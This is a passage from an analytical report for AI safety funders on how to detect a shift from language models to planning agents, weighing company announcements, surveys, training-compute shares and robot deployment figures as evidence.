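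In this experiment, the language model selects what should happen and the world model shows it happening. If Gemini instead used Genie to simulate five possible moves, compared the results and sent the best move to a real robot, the two models together would be a planning agent. The language model would propose the actions and perhaps score them.

The company may be heading that way. The Indian Express quotes the company's view that "hybrid world models", which combine the reasoning of code and language models with simulation, are a promising path. If hybrids become the main approach, much of today's research on language models would still apply, and a funder waiting for a company to abandon language models as the signal to act would never see it.

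### Companies with a language model to lose

Meta's choices deserve more weight than most announcements because it employed LeCun and the team behind V-JEPA 2 for years, so its executives could judge the work from inside. They still put their largest AI investments into language models. That is evidence against an early shift, but not strong evidence, because Meta also needed products that could compete within months and V-JEPA 2 was far from being one. LeCun has suggested that Meta might become one of AMI's first customers.

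The other large developers have committed less. Axios' *AI's next act* (2025) reports that OpenAI has suggested better video models could lead to a world model, and that Google and Meta want world models for robotics and more realistic video. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that xAI had hired specialists from Nvidia to work on world models, with video games as one intended use. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a world model. Judging by their public statements, none of the four plans to replace its main language model with a planning agent.

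Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude?*, counted world-model releases from three other companies, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent, within two weeks in April 2026, and took them as a sign that new companies could lead the next stage of AI. These releases are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, because competitors watch each other and often hurry to publish at the same time.

### Ranking announcements by commitment

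The following scale is an illustration. It ranks announcements by what a developer would lose if the plan failed.

| Announcement | What the developer commits | Cases so far |
|---|---|---|
| Interview or blog post | Some reputation | LeCun's predictions; DeepMind on general AI; OpenAI on video models |
| Paper or public research model | Months of a team's work | V-JEPA 2; PAN 2 |
| New team | Salaries and careers | xAI's reported hires; AMI Labs at its launch |
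| Large budget | Money that could have funded something else | AMI's $1.03 billion; World Labs' $1 billion round and sale to AMD |
| Product that plans with a world model | Customers' trust and liability for failures | None of the companies discussed here |
| Replacement of the main language model | The company's current revenue | None |

Marble and Genie 4 are hard to classify because people can use them, or soon will be able to, but they do not plan. For a funder concerned with planning agents, they are closer to the research models, however popular they become.

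The strength of a budget as evidence also depends on who spends it. AMI spends all its money on world models because it was founded to develop them and has no language model to give up. Its growth shows that investors are willing to take the risk. If Google moved half the computing power it uses to train Gemini into training a planner, that would be stronger evidence, because Google would be taking resources from something that already worked.

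The gap between the fourth and fifth levels matters most. A company can raise a large budget on enthusiasm alone, as has happened here, but to sell a planner it has to show customers that planning helps. Funders should therefore not base a trigger only on total investment in world models. AMI, World Labs and AMD would already have met many plausible thresholds without showing that planning agents were any closer.

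### One name for very different systems

Li calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI, and LeCun says it is becoming a buzzword. According to 蒋, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term has come to stand for everything that current AI systems lack, and she worries that the industry will use it as a label to cover every gap between those systems and general AI.

Runway, a video-generation company, applies the term "world model" to very different products. In September 2026 it introduced Solaris, an "Interface World Model" that draws a computer interface as the user acts, and Praxis-1, a "World Action Model" for controlling robots. A day after Praxis-1, it previewed an operating system built around generated video. *Runway* (Germanidis), an essay that the company's co-chief executive co-wrote for a newsletter the company sponsors, presents all three as applications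 of one general world model. Robotics developers use Praxis-1 as a policy, which they train further for their own machines. The essay's description of Praxis-1 mentions no search over possible actions.

Odyssey, a Californian startup that raised $310 million in June, connects its world model, Odyssey-3, to a specialized controller that turns predictions into commands, according to Inc. Russia. One controller learned from about two hours of recordings of the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and then worked in another game without further training. The result is striking if it holds up, but a controller can turn predictions into commands without comparing several plans. The public preview only generates interactive scenes.

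Company announcements can also highlight scores obtained under favorable conditions. Odyssey reported 66.1 on Physics-IQ Verified, a physics test, from a single run in which a selection method picked one of eight videos for each task. The benchmark's rules require four runs for a record, and the average over four runs without selection was 63.4.

The developers of PAN 2 come closer to the definition used here. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes what they call simulative reasoning, in which an agent simulates what an action would do and checks the result before acting. But they released a model that a planner could use, and building that planner would be a separate achievement.

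A funder can ignore what a system is called and ask the developer whether it predicts the results of its own possible actions, and whether it compares those predictions before it acts. Dreamer 4 makes such predictions but doesn't compare them before acting, because it acts on a trained policy.

### What laboratories may hide

Companies that make the most progress may disclose little of it. Cadena 3 describes a market in which investors let startups work without choosing a single product, while any visible success would attract competitors. On the same panel, Rabbat defended discretion about products. Nothing suggests that AMI is hiding a breakthrough, but a laboratory that had one would have the same incentive to keep it quiet.

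Large developers already keep designs secret. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and architecture from its technical report. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which later press accounts linked to the work behind o1. Outsiders heard of the project ten months before the o1 preview, but the leak did not reveal the method, and some guessed that it involved search.

The more secretive companies are, the less their silence should reassure funders. Suppose a company that had switched to a working planning agent would have a 50 percent chance of announcing it within a year, and a company that had not switched would have a 1 percent chance of falsely announcing that it had. A year of silence would then lower a funder's estimate of the probability that the company had switched from 10 to about 5 percent. If a company that had switched had only a 20 percent chance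 of announcing it, the estimate would fall only to about 8 percent. Funders should therefore be more ready to act on an announcement than to relax after silence.

### What the AAAI survey asked

The best-known survey on the limits of current methods comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its presidential panel on the future of AI research published the results in March 2025. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics, and 76 percent said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

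A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but the larger uncertainty comes from who chose to respond. Academics cannot afford to train the largest models, so they may know less than company researchers about what further scaling would bring. They also have a smaller financial stake in the answer.

The result differs sharply from Byrnes's guess that more than 95 percent of people in AI safety think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. The wording explains part of the difference, because someone who expects language models to succeed after one or two new ideas could call scaling alone unlikely to work and still belong to Byrnes's 95 percent. "Current approaches" also means something different now, because reinforcement learning for long reasoning has gone from new to standard since the survey.

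These answers are hard to apply to the decision about planning agents, mainly because respondents could be pessimistic for different reasons. One might expect LeCun's design to lead, another might expect a mixture of neural networks and symbolic logic, and a third might expect no AGI this century. The share who expect planning agents to lead could be anywhere from a few percent to most of the 76 percent.

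Researchers who like world models also disagree with one another. 蒋 reports that Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Dreamer 4, thinks a system that can represent the rules of the world is already close to AGI, and that robotics now mainly needs more scale and refinement. LeCun regards a world model as one necessary part of an intelligent system. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that larger world models alone would reproduce human thought, which also involves causal reasoning and models of other people's minds. Mitchell adds that current systems lack a sense of what they know and don't know. If she is right, the first capable planners might also estimate their own uncertainty poorly, and the penalties described earlier depend on those estimates.

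A better survey would name several designs and ask respondents how likely each is to be the design of the most capable system in a particular year, with the probabilities adding up to 100 percent. It would also report company researchers' answers separately. No widely cited survey since the AAAI's seems to have done this.

### Forecasts about design are rare

Forecasting sites have many questions about when general AI will arrive but few about what kind of system it will be. One of the two Manifold markets mentioned earlier concerns only HRM. The other, on advances in model architecture, could resolve yes because of a faster kind of language model.

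A public bet between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush has a firmer definition. Frankle wins if transformer-like models still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027; otherwise Rush wins. The bet would not settle this question either, because V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 also use transformers, so planning agents could become the dominant approach even if Frankle won.

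A forecasting question about planning would have to test what the system does, such as "On 31 December 2028, will the highest-scoring system on a named agent benchmark lose at least 20 points when testers switch off its search over predicted outcomes?" Answering it would require the developer's cooperation, and forecasters would have to agree in advance on how to resolve the question if the developer refuses. Even a prediction market with modest participation would give funders a probability they could compare over time, which they can't get from interviews.

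### LeCun's claim and the progress of 2026

LeCun's strongest evidence is about the physical world. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that chatbots cannot pick up a coffee mug, a task that involves geometry, movement and contact. A 2024 study tested a language model trained on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave sensible routes between two points but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests it had learned typical journeys without learning a usable map. LeCun also points to 70 years of AI research in which the problem always turned out harder than people expected.

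Language models have since done well on tasks where this weakness should have shown, most clearly in GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. Small models trained on one kind of data are a poor guide to systems trained on nearly every kind and then improved through practice. But the ARC environments are much simpler than a kitchen, so success there does not refute what LeCun says about robots.

The forecasts of people who expect rapid progress have moved further from his. In *AI #194*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that many people shortened their timelines after METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, published a report on how quickly AI research is accelerating. He says the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now includes an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Thezvi also thinks people have changed their minds too much. Because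 this account is second-hand and the forecasts are about dates rather than architecture, it should change a funder's view of architecture only slightly.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. LeCun's standard is human-level intelligence, including the practical understanding a child has of objects. A system could fall well short of that and still write most of the world's software or run a dangerous cyberattack. A funder could accept his claim and still keep most safety research focused on language models, as long as they remain the most capable systems at writing software and running cyberattacks.

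Language models could also help produce their own successors. If they automate much of AI research in the next few years, as people with short timelines expect, they could design and test planning agents much faster than today's teams can. In that case, even if LeCun is right about the final design, a funder who relied on his three-to-five-year estimate could have far less time than it implies, and the developer might not publicly announce the new system until it was already in use.

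## Computing power spent on training other than next-token prediction

Developers need computing power to train a new system even if they keep it secret. If a developer spent a growing share of its computing power on training other than next-token prediction, that might reveal a shift toward planning agents before any announcement did. But developers publish few of the figures needed to calculate this share, and many systems trained in other ways don't plan.

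### What spending could reveal

Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that all the frontier AI companies are short of processing power for both research and products. A company that uses chips for a planning agent therefore has to delay other research or products.

Developers also spend this computing power before they release a model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4.5 from about May to September 2024. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, so anyone with access to the company's records of computing use could have seen the training run begin about nine months before the release.

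Experiments start even earlier. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models accounted for only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. The figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Early work on a planner would be part of that remaining spending, perhaps a year or more before the company named the planner.

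### Diffusion and joint-embedding prediction

Diffusion trains a network to repair damaged data. For images and video, developers add random noise and train the network to remove it. To generate a picture, the network starts with pure noise and cleans it up over many steps.

Diffusion language models usually hide words instead of adding noise. In the method that Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, describe, the training program picks a masking rate *t* between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The network then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones, and training minimizes

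$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hidden}}-\log p\left(x_i\mid\text{visible tokens}\right)\right]$$

The factor 1/*t* makes up for the smaller number of hidden tokens when *t* is low. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and can fill in several at each step.

The main attraction of diffusion models is speed. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* that open diffusion models generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive models of similar accuracy. Diffusion models may also learn more from repeated text. Ni and colleagues' formula suggests that a model with 10 billion parameters could go through the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before its predictions got worse. A company running out of new text would therefore have a reason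 to switch to diffusion models that is unrelated to planning.

Joint-embedding prediction, the method behind V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, trains a network to predict representations instead of pixels.

### Planning does not depend on the training method

A system's training method does not settle whether it plans, and real systems exist for all four combinations.

| | Searches over predicted outcomes | Does not search |
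|---|---|---|
| **Autoregressive** | LeWorldModel with its planner | GPT-3 |
| **Not autoregressive** | Fast LeWorldModel with its planner | LLaDA, a diffusion language model |

LeWorldModel predicts each representation from earlier ones, so it is autoregressive even though it predicts no tokens. Fast LeWorldModel directly predicts the state after several actions. A funder who counted only non-autoregressive training would include Fast LeWorldModel but leave out LeWorldModel, even though the two do the same job and safety researchers would look for much the same faults in both.

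The same funder would also count LLaDA, which fills in hidden words and has no planner. If a company replaced its chatbot with a faster diffusion model, the non-autoregressive share of its training could rise from almost zero to almost 100% even though the product still did the same work.

### Atlas is both autoregressive and a diffusion model

Some systems don't fit either row. Atlas, which World Labs released in November 2026, works on sequences that can contain text, images, camera positions and depth maps. It generates one element at a time from the elements before it. An element can be a whole image, which Atlas produces by starting with noise and removing it in steps, so World Labs calls it an autoregressive diffusion transformer. The company's October 2025 model, RTFM, had the same design.

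Someone tallying computing power could count all of Atlas's training as either next-token prediction or other training, depending on whether "autoregressive" refers to the order of the elements or to how the model produces each one. World Labs says larger training runs gave the model new abilities, but its announcement doesn't include the amount of computing power they used.

Language models are moving toward the same mixture. Nearly all large diffusion language models now generate text one block at a time, usually 4 to 32 tokens long, and use diffusion only inside each block. With one-token blocks, the model would be predicting the next token, so diffusion and next-token prediction differ partly in block size.

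### Published figures

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For a transformer with *N* parameters that learns from *D* tokens, the usual estimate is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. That works out to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, the same figure Ni and colleagues report. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes diffusion models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens using roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP.

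Video models need a different calculation, based on chip time. Training Seaweed-7B took 665,000 hours on H100 chips, one of the few first-hand figures for a commercial video model, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the growth of AI video. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, a common assumption, that is about 10²⁴ FLOP.

*PhysiCalWorld* (2026) reports that a version of DINO-WM, a world model built for planning, took 41 hours on four graphics chips to learn the Push-T task. Even at full speed, those chips could perform only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations in that time. That figure excludes the earlier training of the image encoder that DINO-WM reuses.

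| System | Output | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Text | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Veo 3 | Video | Probably over 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's guess from quality and resources |
| Movie Gen | Video | Just under 10²⁵ | Reported figure |
| Sora Turbo | Video | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's assumed range |
| Seaweed-7B | Video | About 10²⁴ | Chip-hours |
| LLaDA | Text, by diffusion | 1.1 × 10²³ | Parameters and tokens |
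| 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion models | Text, by diffusion | 2 × 10²² | Parameters and tokens |
| DINO-WM version for Push-T | Representations for a planner | At most 2 × 10²⁰ | Chip-hours |

Training Grok 4 took more than two million times as much computing power as training the DINO-WM version. The gap between language models and planners as a whole is probably smaller, since V-JEPA 2 is much larger than DINO-WM. But around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and all were mainly language models except three video generators. Epoch AI also looked for game-playing systems above that level and found none.

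The estimates for video models are weak. No standard benchmark covers these models, so Epoch inferred their size from users' preferences and the chips each developer could afford. Its range for Sora Turbo spans a factor of 100. Nvidia's video world model is somewhat easier to bound, because *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) gives its training efficiency on 4,096 H100s. Assuming training lasted a month, the total at 40 percent of the cluster's top speed would be about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

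Developers now disclose less about the systems that matter most. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, so either growth has slowed or larger runs have gone unreported.

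Newer company-wide data doesn't show how much computing power goes to training other than next-token prediction, because it doesn't separate types of model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about half of its computing power over the year went to research and training. The estimate of the total ranges from 1.25 to 2.19 million, so a planning project using the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could start or stop without outsiders noticing it in the data.

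### How the share can rise without a planner

Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of computing power in one year, 95 for language models and 5 for research on a video generator that it calls a world model. The next year it launches a video product and uses 200 units, 160 for language models and 40 for video. The share for world models has risen from 5 to 20 percent, but the laboratory has no planner, and its use of computing power for language models has grown by 68 percent. A funder who had promised to move researchers to work on planning agents when the share reached 15 percent would have moved them because of a video product.

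MiniMax comes close to being a real case. Denain and Wu estimate that one video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40 percent of the company's training compute in 2025. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, which is enough to explain the spending without any plan to build agents.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced the end of its Sora video app, which was using a lot of computing power. But a spokesperson told Axios that Sora's research team would keep working on world simulation for robotics. A funder who tracked video compute would have concluded that OpenAI was retreating from world models, even though the work closest to planning continued.

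Inefficient methods can also inflate the share. Wang, He and colleagues trained about 1,700 small models to measure how much computing power diffusion needs to predict text as well as next-token prediction does. Earlier research had estimated 16 times as much. Better scoring and newer designs reduced this to 7.8 times with blocks of 32 tokens, 4.6 times with blocks of 8 and 3.0 times with blocks of 4. A laboratory that trained one ordinary model and one equally good diffusion model with blocks of 8 would therefore use 82 percent of the combined computing power on diffusion.

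### Counting the search

A better measure is the share of research and training compute that goes to systems that choose actions by searching over a learned model's predictions:

$$s=\frac{H_{\text{search}}}{H_{\text{total}}}$$

Here *H* is the number of chip-hours, converted to hours on a standard chip such as the H100. *H*<sub>search</sub> includes failed experiments and unreleased models, and *H*<sub>total</sub> excludes computing power used to serve customers. Chip-hours are a better measure here than FLOP because, as Denain and Wu note, experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. A count of operations would therefore understate planning research while it was still mostly experiments. In the invented laboratory, *s* is zero in both years.

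This definition has to mention search. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) uses "planner" for any model that outputs actions, which would include a policy that imitates recorded movements and never compares alternatives. If a language model might contain a planner, the ablation described for matched comparisons could settle whether its training counts.

Training is harder to count when a planner shares parts with other systems. V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from far more video than the world model its planner uses did. Counting only the world model's training makes it look as if the planner took very little computing power, but the encoder could also serve products that don't plan. Developers could report a narrow figure for training done specifically for planning and a broad one that adds the training of everything the planner reuses. The gap between the two figures may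 widen, since World Labs describes a growing number of robotics projects that start from an existing video model.

Funders would need to know the absolute amount as well as the share. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. If planning had received a steady 1 percent, its computing power would have grown from the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s to about 17,000 with no change in *s*.

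### Who could supply the figure

Developers know what share of their computing power goes to training other than next-token prediction, or could work it out from the records that assign chips to projects. They would be reluctant to publish an exact number because competitors could use it to infer what they were trying. A quarterly range, such as under 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, or over 5 percent, would reveal less and would be enough to trigger a funder's commitment. An auditor could check the range by comparing project records with the total on the company's computing bills. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so most of their bills come from cloud companies, which know how many chips a developer uses but usually not whether those chips are training a planner or a chatbot.

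Stock-market listings have produced some of the best data so far. Denain and Wu could study MiniMax and Z.ai only because both companies disclosed their research computing costs before going public, and they hope for more data when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public. But MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed only totals, without breaking them down by training method.

European regulation may not help much either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says its guidelines identify general-purpose models by two signs: more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. LLaDA would narrowly qualify. A planner that outputs only a robot's movements might not, however much computing power it was trained with. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that specialized models, such as those for gaming, are excluded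 if they lack general abilities.

Without cooperation, outsiders could estimate a minimum by adding up the chip-hours reported in papers. They could then allow for unpublished experiments using Denain and Wu's finding that total research spending was about 4 to 10 times the cost of final runs. That ratio comes from three companies that mostly sell language and video models, so it could be wrong for planning research. Job postings would show which laboratories were hiring for work on search and control, but nobody can reliably estimate chip-hours from them.

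### A new method might need little computing power

Even with a perfect record of *s*, funders could miss a shift if the new method needed little computing power. LeWorldModel trains on one graphics card, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like superintelligence might too. Reasoning models may already have been such a case. Epoch AI assumed that the extra training behind OpenAI's early reasoning models took 1 to 30 percent as much computing power as training the underlying language models, or 1 to 23 percent of the combined total. If that guess is right, a funder waiting for the new kind of training to reach 25 percent of the total would have missed the whole change.

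Small planners are still poor evidence of how much computing power it would take to train a capable one. LeWorldModel and the DINO-WM version learn one simple task at a time, and a system that handled software, factories and conversation would probably need far more data and computing power. World Labs' experience with Atlas also suggests this, though Atlas does not plan. The first successful experiments seem likely to be too small to notice, though the systems built from them will probably be large enough.

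If so, a rise in *s* would be much stronger evidence than no rise. Suppose half of all shifts need too little computing power to show up in *s*, and 60 percent of the others do show up. The chance of seeing a rise before a shift is then 30 percent. Suppose also that the strict definition keeps false alarms to 5 percent. With these invented figures, a rise would lift a funder's estimate of the chance of a shift from 10 to 40 percent, while no rise would lower it only to about 8 percent.

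## Robots in use

Robots on streets and in factories are harder to hide than training runs, but published robot counts give funders limited evidence of a shift to planning agents. The counts often mix purchased robots with robots that do paid work. They rarely show how much people help remotely, and almost never show how a robot chooses its actions.

### How many robots there are

A record 5 million industrial robots were in use worldwide in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, 59 percent of them in China. The IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Shipments of professional service robots reached almost 250,000 in 2025, 117,000 of them for transport and logistics, according to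 the IFR's *Press Releases* (2026).

There are far fewer humanoid robots, and counts of them differ. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) gives IFR's first count, which leaves out consumer and military models. Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* gives a production figure from the research firm Interact Analysis. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) collects three counts, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) adds a fourth from the research firm IDC.

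| Who counted | What they counted | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | Sold for industrial and professional use, 2025 | About 7,000 |
| Interact Analysis | Produced, 2025 | Over 20,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | Shipped worldwide, first half of 2026 | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Shipped worldwide, first half of 2026 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Shipped worldwide, first half of 2026 | Nearly 25,000 |
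| A Chinese industry alliance | Shipped by Chinese companies, first half of 2026 | Over 30,000 |

The alliance's figure for Chinese companies alone is higher than the other three figures for the whole world. Koetsier's headline puts China's share at 95 percent, while TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) puts it at 77.9 percent. Both reports use the same IDC data, but perhaps one counts robots made in China and the other counts robots delivered there.

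### Paid work and remote help

Interact Analysis found that only about 10 percent of the humanoids produced in 2025, roughly 2,000 machines, went into real-world use. Most of the rest were used for research, data collection and entertainment. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that carmakers were running trials with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

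Counterpoint Research attributes more than 60 percent of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 to entertainment, research, education and data collection, 19 percent to guiding visitors and shoppers, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses. That would put about 4,000 humanoids in factories and warehouses. Smart Analytics Global's breakdown, reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), seems very different, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70 percent. The two may be compatible if Smart Analytics Global counts paid stage shows and shop guides as commercial. Neither breakdown measures how much useful work the robots did after delivery.

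Driverless taxis have better records of paid work. In February 2026 Alphabet's Waymo had 3,000 vehicles, which provided more than 400,000 rides and drove more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026). Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026) reports that by March the company provided 500,000 paid rides a week with a fleet of about the same size, so a count of vehicles would have missed the growth. Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet figures, but Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates for the 13 metropolitan areas where the company operated in September.

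California's regulator collects more detail. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September and that its cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles. Hours on the road are therefore a poor measure of paid work.

Remote help is harder to measure. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February. The company told Congress that these agents had never driven its taxis remotely on public roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some agents could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but they had done so only in training.

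Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) takes the ratio of 70 people to 3,000 cars as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show how busy the agents are. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. That could mean three or four 30-second requests for help per ride if the agents were always busy, but most rides might need no help if the agents spent most of their time waiting.

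In February 2026 US Senator Ed Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often remote staff intervene. The companies would not say, according to *Robotaxi companies won’t say how often remote operators intervene* (Hawkins, 2026). Senator Markey's office (2026) published the results in March and described "a stunning lack of transparency". Tesla was the only company that said it allowed remote staff to control the vehicle.

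### Three ways to control a robot

Most industrial robots repeat motions that a person has programmed. An engineer writes a sequence of positions, or moves the arm through them with a handheld controller and records them. Robots with sensors can correct for small differences, such as a part lying at an angle. Programmed motions work well for welding car bodies, because each body arrives in nearly the same place.

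A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a language model that also takes images, extended to output robot actions (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*). Given a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the red mug", it outputs a short series of movements. VLAs are weak on physics because, *mimic-video* (2025) argues, text and still images from the web don't teach a model how objects move, so it has to learn this from expensive recordings of robots.

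A world-action model starts from a model trained on video, which has learned something about how scenes change. Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes three versions. An inverse-dynamics model predicts how the scene will look as the robot does the task, then works out which movements would produce that change. A joint model predicts the future and the movements together. A representation-only model uses what the video model has learned but doesn't generate video while the robot is working.

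None of these is automatically a planning agent. If *o* is the camera image, ℓ the instruction and *a* a series of actions, the inverse-dynamics model and a planner work as follows:

$$\text{inverse dynamics:}\quad \hat o=g(o,\ell),\;\; a=h(o,\hat o)\qquad\qquad \text{planner:}\quad a^*=\arg\min_a\, C\big(f(o,a)\big)$$

In the first, the model predicts a future *ô* from the instruction, then derives the actions from that future. In the second, the planner uses a world model *f* to predict the result of each possible series of actions, and compares the series by the cost *C* of their results. A world-action model that generates only one future has no alternative to compare it with. It would become a planner if it generated several, scored them against an objective and carried out the best.

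Even one predicted future could be useful for safety, since a monitor could stop the robot if the video showed a collision. But the video has to match what the robot will actually do. Nvidia's post describes prompting Google's video model Veo 3.1 to show a robot arm pushing down a toaster lever and then picking up an orange. The motion was smooth, but the lever didn't go all the way down and the arm's pinch gripper turned into a four-fingered hand. Nobody had trained Veo to control robots, and further training on robot data should reduce such errors.

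### What sellers disclose about planning

Companies already offer or use both kinds of learned controller.

| System | Kind | Availability | What it does at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-0 (Physical Intelligence) | VLA | Public weights | Outputs actions directly |
| GR00T N1 (Nvidia) | VLA | Public weights | Outputs actions directly |
| Helix (Figure AI) | VLA | On the company's own humanoids | Outputs actions directly |
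| Praxis-1 (Runway) | World-action model | Public weights and a hosted service | Outputs actions; use of predicted futures not stated on the product page |
| 1X's world model | World-action model | Built into the home robot NEO | Generates video, then derives actions |
| Cosmos 3 Policy (Nvidia) | World-action model | Based on Nvidia's open Cosmos 3 model | Predicts actions and camera views together |

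Runway introduced Praxis-1 on 30 September 2026. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 is now available* (2026), the model takes camera images, the robot's state and a task, and predicts the actions needed to complete the task. Its license allows commercial use. The product page does not mention comparing several possible futures. The sponsored newsletter essay that Germanidis co-wrote reports that the robot maker Standard Bots is working with Runway to deploy Praxis-1 on its arms, which suggests paid work with the model is at an early stage.

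Runway's GWM-1 world model, an older product, comes closer to planning. Runway has offered it for testing robots offline. A developer submits camera images and a sequence of actions, and the model simulates the result. A planner would run this simulation on several sequences before each move, but Runway sells the service to developers who want to evaluate a policy before using it.

1X says that NEO's world model generates video from a written instruction and that the robot's actions come from that video, so NEO predicts before it acts. The company says it offered NEO for $20,000, with priority delivery in 2026, or for $499 a month. A sale doesn't prove that the world model is controlling the robot, because 1X has also offered to have its staff operate NEO remotely for chores it hasn't learned.

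The label "world-action model" will probably become less informative. Nvidia's post reports that two such systems, DreamZero and Fast-WAM, worked best when their training on robot data included predicting video, yet Fast-WAM generates no video at run time. The post's author expects a hybrid of the two learned approaches to win, and Counterpoint says developers are already adding world models to VLAs. According to the post, nobody has yet made a clean matched comparison between the approaches. *OpenWAM* (2026) notes that world-action models differ from one another in several respects at once, which makes it hard to tell which design choices matter.

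### Why robot counts are a weak trigger

Counts of robots in use lag behind research. UniPi, an early world-action model, dates from 2023, three years before Praxis-1, and putting large numbers of robots to work would take longer still. New kinds of robots also start as a small share of the total, because most robots in use are older. If a tenth of the industrial robots that IFR expects factories to install in 2026 were planning agents, they would make up only about 1 percent of all industrial robots in use at the end of the year.

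Robot numbers also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to how robots choose actions. In 2025, installations rose 38 percent in Brazil and fell 19 percent in Japan. IFR thinks investment by Chinese carmakers most likely caused the jump in demand from Brazilian car factories. Government subsidies support many of the humanoid projects that Interact Analysis studied. China long required about one remote operator for every three driverless cars, according to Human Progress, so a change in that rule could alter both the cost of a fleet and how much human help the cars appear to need.

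Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2025 and 19,100 in the first half of 2026. A funder who had promised to act when shipments tripled would already have acted. But the totals don't separate robots that plan from those that follow a program or a trained policy, and according to Counterpoint, most of the robots went to performance venues, classrooms and laboratories.

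The opposite error, overlooking a capable planning agent, could be more serious. An agent that writes software, trades shares or attacks computer networks doesn't need a body, so it could become the most capable system in the world without appearing in the robot statistics.

### What deployment can still reveal

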